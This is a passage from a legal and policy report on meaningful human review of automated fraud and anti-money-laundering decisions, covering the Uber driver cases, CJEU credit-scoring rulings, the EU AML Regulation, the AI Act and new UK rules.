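One reply is that Green's evidence is mostly about people checking outputs, whereas an accused person who contests a decision gives the reviewer new evidence. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to be more vigilant than the software. Michigan reversed roughly 1,000 of its staff cases because of such evidence.

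Another reply is that a sham review legitimises a system only if courts and regulators accept it. If they ask for proof that the reviewers affected decisions, a firm gains no legal advantage by hiring people to click "confirm". But somebody has to bring the case, and most people who lose an account will not sue.

It's also unclear how Green's remedy would apply to banks, since they don't put their fraud models to a public vote. A financial regulator could still demand the evidence. On balance, the replies defend the right to contest a decision well, but routine checking less well. The value of routine checking depends on how the firm sets it up, which was the issue in the Uber cases.

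### Two employees who had to agree

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They said software had made the decision, and they wanted to know how. Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber said that two employees of its Operational Risk team then looked at the case, and that it closed an account only if both agreed.

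The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its review by two employees and ruled on 11 March 2021 that the decisions were not fully automated. It had not looked into what the employees did. Gellert and colleagues explain that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description.

The drivers did not leave with nothing. Uber had never told two of the four what they were supposed to have done, so the court ordered it to give those two the personal data behind its decision. (In a separate case the same court had ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers. Uber did not turn up to defend that one, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, so it reveals little about how judges would weigh the evidence.)

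Gellert and colleagues thought at the time that the decisions were clearly not automated, since a team had made them. They also noted that, under European guidelines, a decision still counts as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it. Adding a second employee who does the same doesn't change that, and the appeal was decided on this point.

### The driver Uber had interviewed

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. The fullest account in English is *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. Uber explained that a program called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of the risk team made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

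Uber did not explain to the court how its employees had influenced these decisions in practice, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked from Kraków, and that there were no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (also quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023), so the closures broke Article 22.

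Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account. The court thought this made real human involvement plausible, and that driver lost.

The court found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team did more than approve everything the software flagged. It did not establish that the team had actually done so, and the case therefore depended on Uber's records as much as on its conduct. The court also did not make interviews compulsory. An interview is good evidence that someone thought about the case, but so are notes on what the reviewer checked, or figures for how often reviewers reject an alert. An interviewer who isn't allowed to change the result would be as symbolic as any other reviewer without that power.

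The three drivers also won the right to an explanation. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision. Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, discusses this part of the ruling in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). Uber has to disclose which factors it considered and how much weight it gave them at an aggregate level. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court ruled that this could not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 a court found that Uber still had not complied and put the penalty at €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

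The court limited this right to fully automated decisions, which leaves a large gap that Metikoš regrets. The driver whom Uber interviewed had no right to learn how the software worked, even though it had triggered the case. Someone who gets a proper human review may therefore learn less about the algorithm than someone who gets a fake one. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

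### The fine for temporary suspensions

The drivers' lawsuit was about permanent account closures, which at least two employees had approved, while the Dutch authority's decision of 17 August 2026 was about a cruder practice.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority found that Uber had suspended drivers with a "complete absence of human intervention", temporarily for suspected fraud and both temporarily and permanently for low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

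Sterling's August 2026 Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of Uber's fraud alerts. The company's systems might flag a driver on suspicion of taking a detour to inflate the fare, or of accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Both alerts rely on guesses about intent. A driver might also take a detour because a road is closed or a passenger asked to stop at a cash machine, and a person could have asked the driver about it.

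Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently closed such accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent closures over ratings, and said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. A spokesperson said in Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) that the fraud suspensions ended in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022. Drivers can now dispute a suspension and get a human review.

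On fraud, the authority objected to the temporary suspensions, so it doesn't help Uber much that people reviewed the permanent closures. An appeal court had also already found that review largely symbolic for three drivers. The figure of 126 leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. PPC Land notes that the authority has not published a number for them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the fine is proportionate.

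The length of the suspensions matters because Article 22 only covers decisions with significant effects. Losing access to the app for an hour is an annoyance, but losing it for a week could mean missing the rent. The authority treated the loss of income during a suspension as significant enough.

The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the harm done. The GDPR caps fines of this kind at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. With turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025, Uber could have been fined up to €1.78 billion, and its fine was a little under half of that. The authority has not said how much of the total was for fraud suspensions, for ratings or for the lack of information.

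PPC Land reports that Uber has already appealed. The fine may well shrink, since one analysis from May 2026 found that courts had annulled or were still considering close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines regulators had imposed. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The temporary suspensions are the main concern for banks. Fraud teams commonly block first and review the next morning, which is often sensible because stolen money moves fast. If the block is serious enough to fall under Article 22, the morning review does not make the original decision human, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions to cover the hours before the review. It probably has a decent argument for blocking a suspicious card payment. It would have a harder time justifying a freeze on a whole account that began on a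 Friday night and that nobody reviewed until Monday.

### When the score is the decision

Banks often get fraud scores from a card network or a specialist vendor. Each side can then say that it didn't make an automated decision, because the supplier only provided a score and the bank only used it. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company.

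A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the details secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court handling the case observed that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer whose score was too low.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise people would be left without an explanation. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the company that calculated it would not have to explain it because it had made no decision.

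The ruling was about creditworthiness, but its reasoning doesn't seem specific to loans. Suppose a vendor scores payments for fraud and a bank closes the account whenever the score passes 90, with an employee confirming each closure. If the employee almost never disagrees, the vendor's score is plausibly the decision, and the vendor needs its own exception to the rule. If the bank calculates the score in-house, there is no gap in responsibility because the same firm is responsible for both steps, but the bank must still show that the employee has a real role in the decision.

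"Almost never disagrees" needs some care. Agreement with a very accurate score may simply be correct. In the worked example from the first section, software raised 10,890 alerts and only 900 were right. Say the bank's investigators confirm 95% of them:

- confirmed alerts: 95% of 10,890 ≈ 10,350
- confirmed alerts that are wrong: at least 10,350 − 900 = 9,450

A competent investigator who weighed the evidence would not get that many wrong, so the score must be determining the decisions. If nine in ten alerts were right, the same 95% agreement rate would not be alarming. A bank has to know roughly how often its alerts are right to interpret its agreement rate, and many banks don't, especially in anti-money laundering (AML).

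At the other extreme, an investigator who uses the score only to choose which case to open next, and who dismisses most cases, does not draw strongly on it in the sense that concerned the court. The queue still determines who gets investigated, as it did for the Dutch parents, but the SCHUFA ruling does not obviously address that.

### What the customer can ask to know

In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires, in a case concerning the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found that she was not creditworthy enough.

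The court held that the company must explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, since few people could use either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

For example, suppose a bank's software blocks accounts at a fraud score of 80, and a customer's account scores 91. The bank tells the customer that the score was high mainly because someone logged in from a new phone and sent £2,000 to a new payee within ten minutes. From the customer's usual phone, the same transfer would have scored 60 and gone through. The customer can then explain, for example, that the old phone broke that morning. They wouldn't have known to mention this if the bank had said only "Our systems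 detected unusual activity".

The same explanation would also help a thief, who would learn to use the old phone or wait a day. Banks therefore have a stronger case for secrecy here than credit agencies do. But the court did not allow companies to withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. They have to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A bank might well be allowed to keep the exact threshold secret but still have to disclose the main reasons. If the bank suspects money laundering, separate secrecy rules may limit what it can reveal.

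Courts and regulators have started to press for explanations of individual scores. According to PPC Land, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculated them.

### What a reviewer needs

None of these rulings gives a firm instructions for setting up a review. The Dutch authority tried to supply some in its guidance on meaningful human intervention. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published the result that July. Applied to a bank's fraud or AML alerts, its advice comes down to five things:

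- **Information.** The reviewer needs the evidence behind the alert as well as the score, along with anything that points the other way. For the cardholder 500 miles from home, that includes the train ticket and the hotel deposit. It should also be possible to get facts that are missing, which usually means contacting the customer.
- **Competence.** The reviewer has to understand the kind of case and the limits of the software, including how often its alerts are wrong and which groups of customers it tends to flag. Knowing about automation bias is worthwhile, though it is no cure.
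- **Time.** Suppose six reviewers share the 10,890 alerts over 20 eight-hour days. Each must clear about 91 a day, which leaves a little over five minutes per alert. That is enough to dismiss an obvious false positive, but not to call a customer and wait for the documents.
- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to overrule the software and, as PPC Land says of the draft, must do so when the case calls for it. A rule like the one proposed in Michigan, that examiners need a manager's approval to disagree, makes this unlikely.
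- **A suitable interface.** The screen should make it as easy to reject an alert as to confirm it, and should show the evidence without burying it under a large red score. If the reviewer has to open four other programs to find the customer's history, many will stop at the score.

A bank can't make up for a missing item by doing well on the others. For example, an expert may have an excellent display and plenty of time to study it, but the review is only a formality if the account will close whatever the expert thinks.

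The bank should also be able to prove all this later, which Uber failed to do in 2023. Recording what the reviewer looked at, how long the review took and whether the customer had a say would help. Such records can also embarrass an organisation, as Michigan's case log did. The bank can also slip old cases with known answers into the queue, including some that the software got wrong, and count how often reviewers catch the mistakes. That count would provide, without a lawsuit, something close to the evidence Green wants before anyone relies on human oversight.

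## The EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the AI Act

From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, the EU's new anti-money-laundering (AML) regulation, will require banks in the EU to have "meaningful human intervention" in some of the decisions they reach with AML software. Article 14 of the AI Act, which people often cite as the source of this requirement, doesn't apply to most fraud and AML systems. Even where it applies, it doesn't generally require a person to make the final decision.

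The AML Regulation applies to "obliged entities", which include banks, insurers, crypto firms, lawyers, estate agents and, from July 2029, some football clubs. Nonnemann explains in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that the regulation supplements the GDPR and does not create a separate data protection regime. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore continues to apply.

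### What banks may automate, and on what conditions

Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows obliged entities to adopt decisions that result from automated processes, or from processes involving AI, as long as they meet conditions on data, human intervention and the customer's rights. This could be the authorising law that a bank needs under Article 22 before it lets software make a serious decision about a customer. Article 76(5)'s wording is also broader than Article 22's "based solely on", because a process can involve AI and still end with an investigator's decision.

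The software may use only data that the firm obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which covers customer due diligence. This means the checks a firm makes on who its customers are, what they want the account for and whether their transactions fit. The software presumably could not use marketing data that the bank bought from a broker.

Device data are a harder case. Fraud teams rely on them heavily, but banks often collect them for security rather than due diligence. In June 2026 AMLA (2026), the EU's new AML authority, published draft guidelines on monitoring customers, which is a Chapter III duty. According to Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group that replied to AMLA's consultation, the draft includes IP addresses and device locations among the triggers for reviewing a customer. If the final guidelines keep these triggers, banks will have a good argument that device data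 qualify. Privacy First wants AMLA to remove them, because people log in from cafés and use VPNs, and a criminal could use an innocent person's internet connection.

It's also unclear how far the software may use information from other banks. Article 75, which allows firms to share information in partnerships, is outside Chapter III. AMLA and the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, are writing joint guidelines on Article 75. They plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027, according to MLex (2026), so banks may not have a final answer by July.

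The condition on human intervention covers decisions:

- to enter into a business relationship with a customer, or to refuse to enter into or maintain one
- to carry out an occasional transaction, or to refuse to
- to increase or decrease the extent of the due diligence checks on a customer

An occasional transaction takes place outside a lasting customer relationship, as when a tourist sends cash home from a money-transfer shop. A transfer from someone's existing bank account is not an occasional transaction, so blocking one is not a decision on this list. Changing the extent of the checks might mean asking a shopkeeper for two years of invoices when the bank previously required only an ID.

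The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is both accurate and appropriate. A decision can be accurate but inappropriate. For example, software may correctly detect that a customer has not answered three letters asking for documents, but closing the account is still inappropriate if the customer is in hospital.

Read literally, the condition applies to accepting customers as well as rejecting them. Suppose an online bank opens 2,000 accounts a day and a person spends five minutes on each. That takes 10,000 minutes, or about 21 employees working eight-hour days, mostly to approve customers who raised no concerns. A bank might argue that staff need only set the rules and check a sample. That would be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a text that makes "any decision" of this kind subject to human intervention.

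The text also doesn't specify when the person has to intervene. A review before the account closes fits the purpose best, since it is difficult to ensure that a decision is appropriate after it has blocked someone's rent payment. Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful" either. The Uber rulings and the Dutch guidance on human intervention are the obvious sources for a definition, and both would rule out a reviewer who can't change the result. For the decisions on this list, the common claim that EU law requires a human to make the final decision is roughly right, though "intervention" leaves some room for software to do most of the work.

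Finally, Article 76(5) lets the customer obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. This could close the gap in the GDPR that left the driver Uber had interviewed without a right to an explanation. A bank customer in the same position would have that right because the process involved AI. However, the right covers only the decision, so the explanation may reveal less about the software than the GDPR's "logic involved". The article also doesn't specify who hears the challenge or whether the account stays open in the meantime.

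### Secrecy around suspicion reports

Reports under Article 69 are the EU's version of suspicious activity reports (SARs), which firms send to a national financial intelligence unit, the public body that analyses them. Customers cannot demand an explanation or bring a challenge "in relation to a report" of this kind. The regulation also forbids firms to tip off the customer, because someone who learns of a report can empty the account, destroy invoices or warn accomplices before the police act.

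A bank can also tip off customers by staying silent. Suppose it closes 100 accounts, 30 of them after filing a report, and explains only the other 70 closures. The 30 customers who get no explanation can infer that they were reported. The bank would do better to give all 100 a true explanation that does not mention any report, for example that it could not establish where €40,000 came from. US regulators allow banks to do something similar.

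It is less certain whether an EU bank must explain those 30 closures. The phrase "in relation to a report" might cover only the report itself, or also an account closure that followed from it. The broader reading would protect investigations better, but it would deny customers an explanation when the bank suspects them of a crime.

On either reading, the exception doesn't affect the requirement for human intervention. A bank that reports a customer and then closes the account still needs a person to consider the closure. That person may be the only one able to catch a mistake, because a customer who doesn't know about the suspicion can't correct it. But filing the report is not on the list of decisions that need human intervention, so Article 76(5) doesn't settle whether software may file one by itself.

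### Which of the five decisions need a person

An alert can lead to any of the five decisions described in the background section, and Article 76(5) requires human intervention in all cases for only one of them.

| Decision | Does Article 76(5) require human intervention? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a payment | Not for a payment from an existing account | Refusing an occasional transaction does require it |
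| Closing an alert | No | AMLA's draft would allow software to close some alerts |
| Filing a suspicion report | No | The customer also has no right to an explanation or a challenge |
| Refusing or dropping a customer | Yes | Accepting a customer requires it too |
| Declaring someone a fraudster | No | If software then rejects the person as a customer, the rejection requires it |

Even where the table has a "no", Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to decisions with serious effects, so a bank isn't necessarily free to leave the decision to software. A fraud marker that leads one bank after another to reject someone surely has a serious effect. It is debatable whether Article 76(5) covers decisions that are purely about fraud, because firms may use personal data under the AML Regulation only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. A bank that drops a customer for using stolen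 cards is probably also worried about criminal proceeds, but if it isn't, the GDPR may be the only relevant law.

AMLA's draft would let a firm temporarily suspend or restrict a customer's transactions when it can't get up-to-date information, before it ends the relationship. *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), from the Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payment firms, points out that the draft sets no time limit. So under Article 76(5) alone, a bank would need a person to close an account but could let software freeze it for weeks. Article 22 would probably still apply, as the Dutch authority found for Uber's temporary suspensions, because losing access to one's salary for a fortnight is a serious effect.

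Under AMLA's draft guidelines, software may close an alert if automated analysis finds nothing suspicious or unusual and no other important sign of risk, according to *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a summary by the law firm CMS. One could argue that closing an alert is a decision to maintain the relationship with the customer and therefore needs a person, but AMLA doesn't seem to think so.

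This could do a lot of good. Take the 10,890 alerts from the background section, of which 900 were right, and suppose that software correctly closes 80% of the false ones but also closes 5% of the true ones:

- false alerts closed: 80% of 9,990 = 7,992
- true alerts closed: 5% of 900 = 45
- alerts left: 10,890 − 8,037 = 2,853, of which 855 (30%) are right

Six reviewers with 20 working days would have about 20 minutes per alert instead of five, which is enough to call some of the customers. However, the bank would dismiss 45 frauds it had detected without anyone reviewing them. It would have to review a random sample of the closed alerts to find out whether the real number was 45 or 450.

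### AMLA's draft on human oversight

AMLA's draft guidelines contain little about what a human reviewer should do. They call for effective human oversight of advanced tools "where appropriate", according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026). They would also require firms to train staff and have people who can critically assess a tool's output, as PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* reports. Privacy First complains that the draft never requires human intervention to be meaningful. In AMLA's defence, the guidelines are about monitoring under Article 26, and the word "meaningful" is already in Article 76, but banks would benefit from guidance on how to apply it.

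The draft is more specific about explanations. A bank must be able to explain the tool's role and results to its supervisor, but it doesn't have to understand every technical detail of the model. If it buys the tool from a vendor, it must get enough information to oversee and challenge it. The Electronic Money Association wants AMLA to confirm that this doesn't include source code, model parameters or training data. That seems reasonable for most purposes. An investigator who wants to know why a customer's score rose needs the transactions and factors behind it, and would have little use for the source code. But someone checking the model for discrimination might well need to know what went into the training data.

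The consultation closed on 3 September 2026, and AMLA planned to publish the final guidelines in the last quarter of the year. They do not appear to be out yet.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

People often cite Article 14 of the AI Act as the source of a supposed duty to have a person make the final decision on a fraud alert. A 2024 research framework for fraud investigation does so, for example.

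It applies to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
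- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias by name, but it requires providers only to enable people to stay aware of the bias, and awareness is a weak remedy. The power to override the system's output matters more, as does a separate duty in Article 26, which requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

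Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each result. A bank could, in principle, satisfy it with software that blocks cards by itself while a trained employee watches for problems and can reverse any block. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, under which at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This special rule would make little sense if Article 14 already required a person to confirm every output of every high-risk system.

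### Why most fraud and AML systems are not high-risk

The European Union's AI Act classifies stand-alone software, such as a fraud model, as high-risk based on a closed list of uses in *Annex III*. The closest entry for a bank is point 5(b), which covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, but exempts AI that detects financial fraud.

A model that scores card payments for fraud hardly needs the fraud-detection exception in point 5(b), because it doesn't judge whether the cardholder can repay a loan. The exception matters more for credit applications. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave the example of a tool that looks for forged identity documents or altered bank statements. Paragraphs 306 to 308 place such a tool outside point 5(b) if its main purpose is fraud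 detection, even if the lender also uses the result to judge creditworthiness.

Recital 58 of the act also excludes AI systems from the high-risk class if EU law provides for them in order to detect fraud in financial services. But recitals aren't legally binding, and it isn't clear which commercial fraud models EU law "provides for".

AML systems that don't assess creditworthiness are outside point 5(b), but not because of the fraud exception. In paragraph 309 of the draft, the Commission denies AML systems that exception because other EU laws regulate AML work and because it is "not related to financial fraud", although AML work often involves the proceeds of fraud. The lack of an exception would matter if a bank used one linked system to check loan applicants for money laundering and to score their ability to repay. That system could be high-risk, and the bank couldn't invoke the fraud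 exception for the AML part.

Annex III also includes systems that the police, or others acting on their behalf, use to profile people while investigating crime. A bank monitors its customers because the AML Regulation obliges it to, which is not quite the same as acting on behalf of the police, though one could argue that looking for launderers is police work, and Privacy First describes AML checks as a public task. Financial intelligence units are closer to law enforcement, but the AI Act's *Recital 59* excludes their systems from the law-enforcement category when the units carry out administrative analysis under AML law.

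The AI Act treats benefit fraud very differently. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. One European Commission example, much like the Dutch childcare-benefit model, is software that flags applications with signs of fraud and passes them to a human case handler. The Commission classes this as high-risk because the flag itself can lead to further scrutiny, delay or refusal. Michigan's system might still have fallen outside the act, because it followed fixed rules written by people, and the act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output. Article 76(5) of the AML Regulation would cover such a system at a bank, since it applies to "automated processes" as well as AI.

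In paragraph 70 of the draft, the Commission says that whether a use is on the list depends on the system's intended purpose, not on human involvement. A benefits model therefore stays high-risk if the provider adds a case handler, and a bank's AML model doesn't become high-risk if no one reviews its alerts. The act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The human role can matter for that exemption, but systems that profile people can't use it.

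All this relies partly on draft guidelines. The Commission has said that it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, but it does not seem to have done so yet. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges. The exception for fraud detection in credit scoring is in the act itself, though, so a change to the guidelines would not remove it.

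The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including Article 14, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed even if the standards are late again. Banks will therefore have to comply with Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation almost five months before Article 14 applies to benefit-fraud models.

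### Discrimination in banks' AML checks

The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on bills, reviewed the Netherlands' plans for the new AML rules in August 2026. It noted research showing that people are "sometimes discriminated against in their dealings with financial institutions", according to a machine translation that Privacy First quotes. It added that someone who cannot get a current account cannot participate fully in society.

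Several Dutch organisations had already looked into the problem. The consulting firm KPMG and I&O Research published a study in 2024, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights drew attention to discrimination by banks in January 2025. In March 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that banks' AML checks had large consequences for the public and that their benefits were unknown. Privacy First says the harm extends beyond foreign nationals and people with foreign-sounding names to a range of organisations and sectors.

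It also says that ING, one of the largest Dutch banks, acknowledged "widespread discrimination". But the title of ING's own statement refers to preventing *ervaren discriminatie*, or "experienced discrimination", which is a weaker admission. The KPMG study also examined experienced discrimination. Customers' accounts are good evidence that the checks hurt and humiliate people, but weaker evidence of how often banks treat similar customers differently, or of whether the cause is a model, a rule or an investigator.

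A bank could investigate this by comparing how often its questions turn something up. Say it asks 500 customers with foreign-sounding names and 500 others to explain a transfer:

- reportable activity among those with foreign-sounding names: 10 of 500 = 2%
- reportable activity among the others: 40 of 500 = 8%

The lower rate suggests that the bank questions people with foreign-sounding names on weaker evidence. It isn't proof, because banks rarely learn whether the activity they reported was criminal. If investigators were also quicker to suspect people with foreign-sounding names, the 2% would be too high and the test would understate the bias.

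Banks usually have to infer ethnic origin from names, which are a crude guide. Ethnic origin is sensitive data, so a bank that collected it to test its AML model properly for bias could face legal trouble. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, should make such testing easier. The Act's permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias now also covers AI systems that are not high-risk, provided the use is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

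Article 76 of the AML Regulation has its own limited rule on discrimination. Firms may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, only if they make no decisions based on those data that would lead to "biased and discriminatory outcomes". The same condition applies to data on criminal convictions and offences. If a bank's software rated customers as riskier because they donated to a mosque, the rule would plausibly apply, because the payments reveal their religion.

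Because nationality isn't sensitive data, the rule would not clearly cover decisions based on it. Banks have legitimate reasons to record nationality, such as identifying a customer. But in its comments on the events that would trigger a review under AMLA's draft, Privacy First asks what nationality has to do with whether someone is a criminal. General equality law still applies, as it did to the Dutch tax office.

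The requirement for human intervention should help some individual customers, because it covers decisions to increase due diligence, and intrusive questions are a large part of what Dutch customers complain about. An investigator might see that a flagged transfer is money for a relative's funeral and leave the customer alone. But as with the Dutch benefits model, reviewing cases one by one won't reveal a bias in whom the software flags. Somebody has to compare groups of customers to find it. The Council of State thought it was still unclear who would monitor whether banks obey the ban on discrimination, and advised the Dutch government to explain how supervisors will be able to monitor this.

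## Rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

A UK bank may now let software close a customer's account before anyone has looked at the case, if the decision doesn't rely on sensitive data and the customer can get a human review afterwards. In the US, no federal anti-money-laundering (AML) rule requires a person to decide on an alert, and regulators want to judge banks mainly by how well their whole AML programme works. The EU will require more human involvement than either country once Article 76(5) of its AML Regulation applies in July 2027.

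### The UK's replacement for Article 22

When the UK left the EU, it kept its own copy of the GDPR, the UK GDPR, including Article 22's ban and three exceptions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026.

The new articles cover much the same decisions as before. Article 22A calls them "significant" decisions and treats one as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". But for most data, a bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as an interest in preventing fraud that outweighs the customer's interests, and it must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. The customer must be able to:

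- get information about the decision
- give their side
- obtain human intervention
- contest the decision

A bank can therefore freeze an account on a Friday night more easily in the UK than in the EU, because it doesn't need an exception to cover the weekend. It must still tell the customer and have somebody available to review the freeze. Article 22C sets no deadline for the review. Under Article 22D, the government can set one by regulation, if Parliament approves, and can also define which kinds of review count as meaningful.

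A sham review also has different consequences in the UK. In Amsterdam, Uber's account closures were unlawful because the company failed to show that its reviewers did more than a symbolic check. Under the new UK rules, such closures would still count as solely automated, but they could be lawful if drivers received the information, the hearing and a genuine review on request.

Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, or biometric data that identify a person. If a banking app locks an account because a face scan doesn't match the customer, and the decision is significant and no one reviews it first, the bank needs a specific legal basis. It must have either explicit consent for all the data behind the decision, or a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires or authorises the decision. The restriction applies even to decisions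 that rely only partly on sensitive data. Its scope is unclear, since ordinary payment records can also reveal someone's religion or health. Data about crimes are not on the list of sensitive data, so software can reject an applicant because of a fraud marker without triggering the restriction.

The same act lets firms use personal data for certain pre-approved purposes, called recognised legitimate interests, without weighing them against the person's interests. Preventing crime is one of these purposes, but a firm can't rely on recognised legitimate interests for significant decisions that it leaves to software. A bank that wants to freeze accounts automatically must weigh its purpose against the customer's interests or find another legal basis.

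The act has separate rules for the police and other law-enforcement bodies. They can withhold the safeguards if applying them would prejudice an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This is sensible, because someone who doesn't know about a decision can't ask for a review. Article 22C has no equivalent rule for banks, even though a bank customer may be equally unaware of a suspicious activity report (SAR).

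### What counts as human involvement in the UK

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which explains how the ICO interprets the new articles. It updated the draft on 31 March 2026 to reflect the new law. The guidance was still marked as a draft in June, so the final wording may differ.

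Like the Dutch authority, the ICO wants a reviewer with the competence, information and authority to change the outcome. It wants this review for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough because unchecked decisions have no human involvement, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement. The firm should also record what the reviewer did.

The review must come before the firm applies the decision, so checking an overnight block the next morning is too late, as in the EU. If the block is significant, the customer is then entitled to the safeguards. Software can still do most of the preparation. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who keeps arriving late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO considers the manager's review meaningful involvement.

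The ICO says that an automated freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud "can be a significant decision" because of its effect on the person's finances. That effect may be much more serious for some customers than for others. Say a bank automatically blocks 1,000 accounts over a weekend. Most of the customers have another account, but a few are stranded abroad or can't buy food. Unless the bank can confidently identify those few, the ICO advises giving all 1,000 customers the safeguards.

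The ICO doesn't count every automatic result as a decision. If a business decides which types of payment card to accept, software that rejects the others is only applying a human's rule. A bank could argue that its fixed fraud rules work the same way, and might succeed for a simple ban on payments to a certain country. The ICO's definition would probably cover the Michigan unemployment system, which also followed fixed rules but used them to evaluate people's wages and answers and conclude that they had lied. Articles 22A to 22D would not have banned its automated fraud findings outright, but the notices that many claimants saw too late would have been poor safeguards.

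Oddly, customers who do get a proper review have no right under Article 22C to contest the decision or get a second review, because it isn't solely automated. They have to rely on other data rights and the bank's complaints process. The driver Uber interviewed had a similar problem when he asked how its software worked.

### The nominated officer

UK law assigns one of the five decisions to a person. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a bank must appoint an individual as its nominated officer, often called the money laundering reporting officer. When an employee reports a suspicion internally, the officer must consider it alongside other relevant information the bank holds and decide whether there are grounds to suspect money laundering. If there are, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires the officer to report to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. An officer who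 fails to report can go to prison for up to five years.

Software can collect the evidence and draft the report, but the officer is still responsible for the decision. This duty begins with an internal report, so an alert that software closes without any employee seeing it never reaches the officer. Other bank employees also commit an offence if they fail to pass on a suspicion, but this rule does little about alerts that nobody has read.

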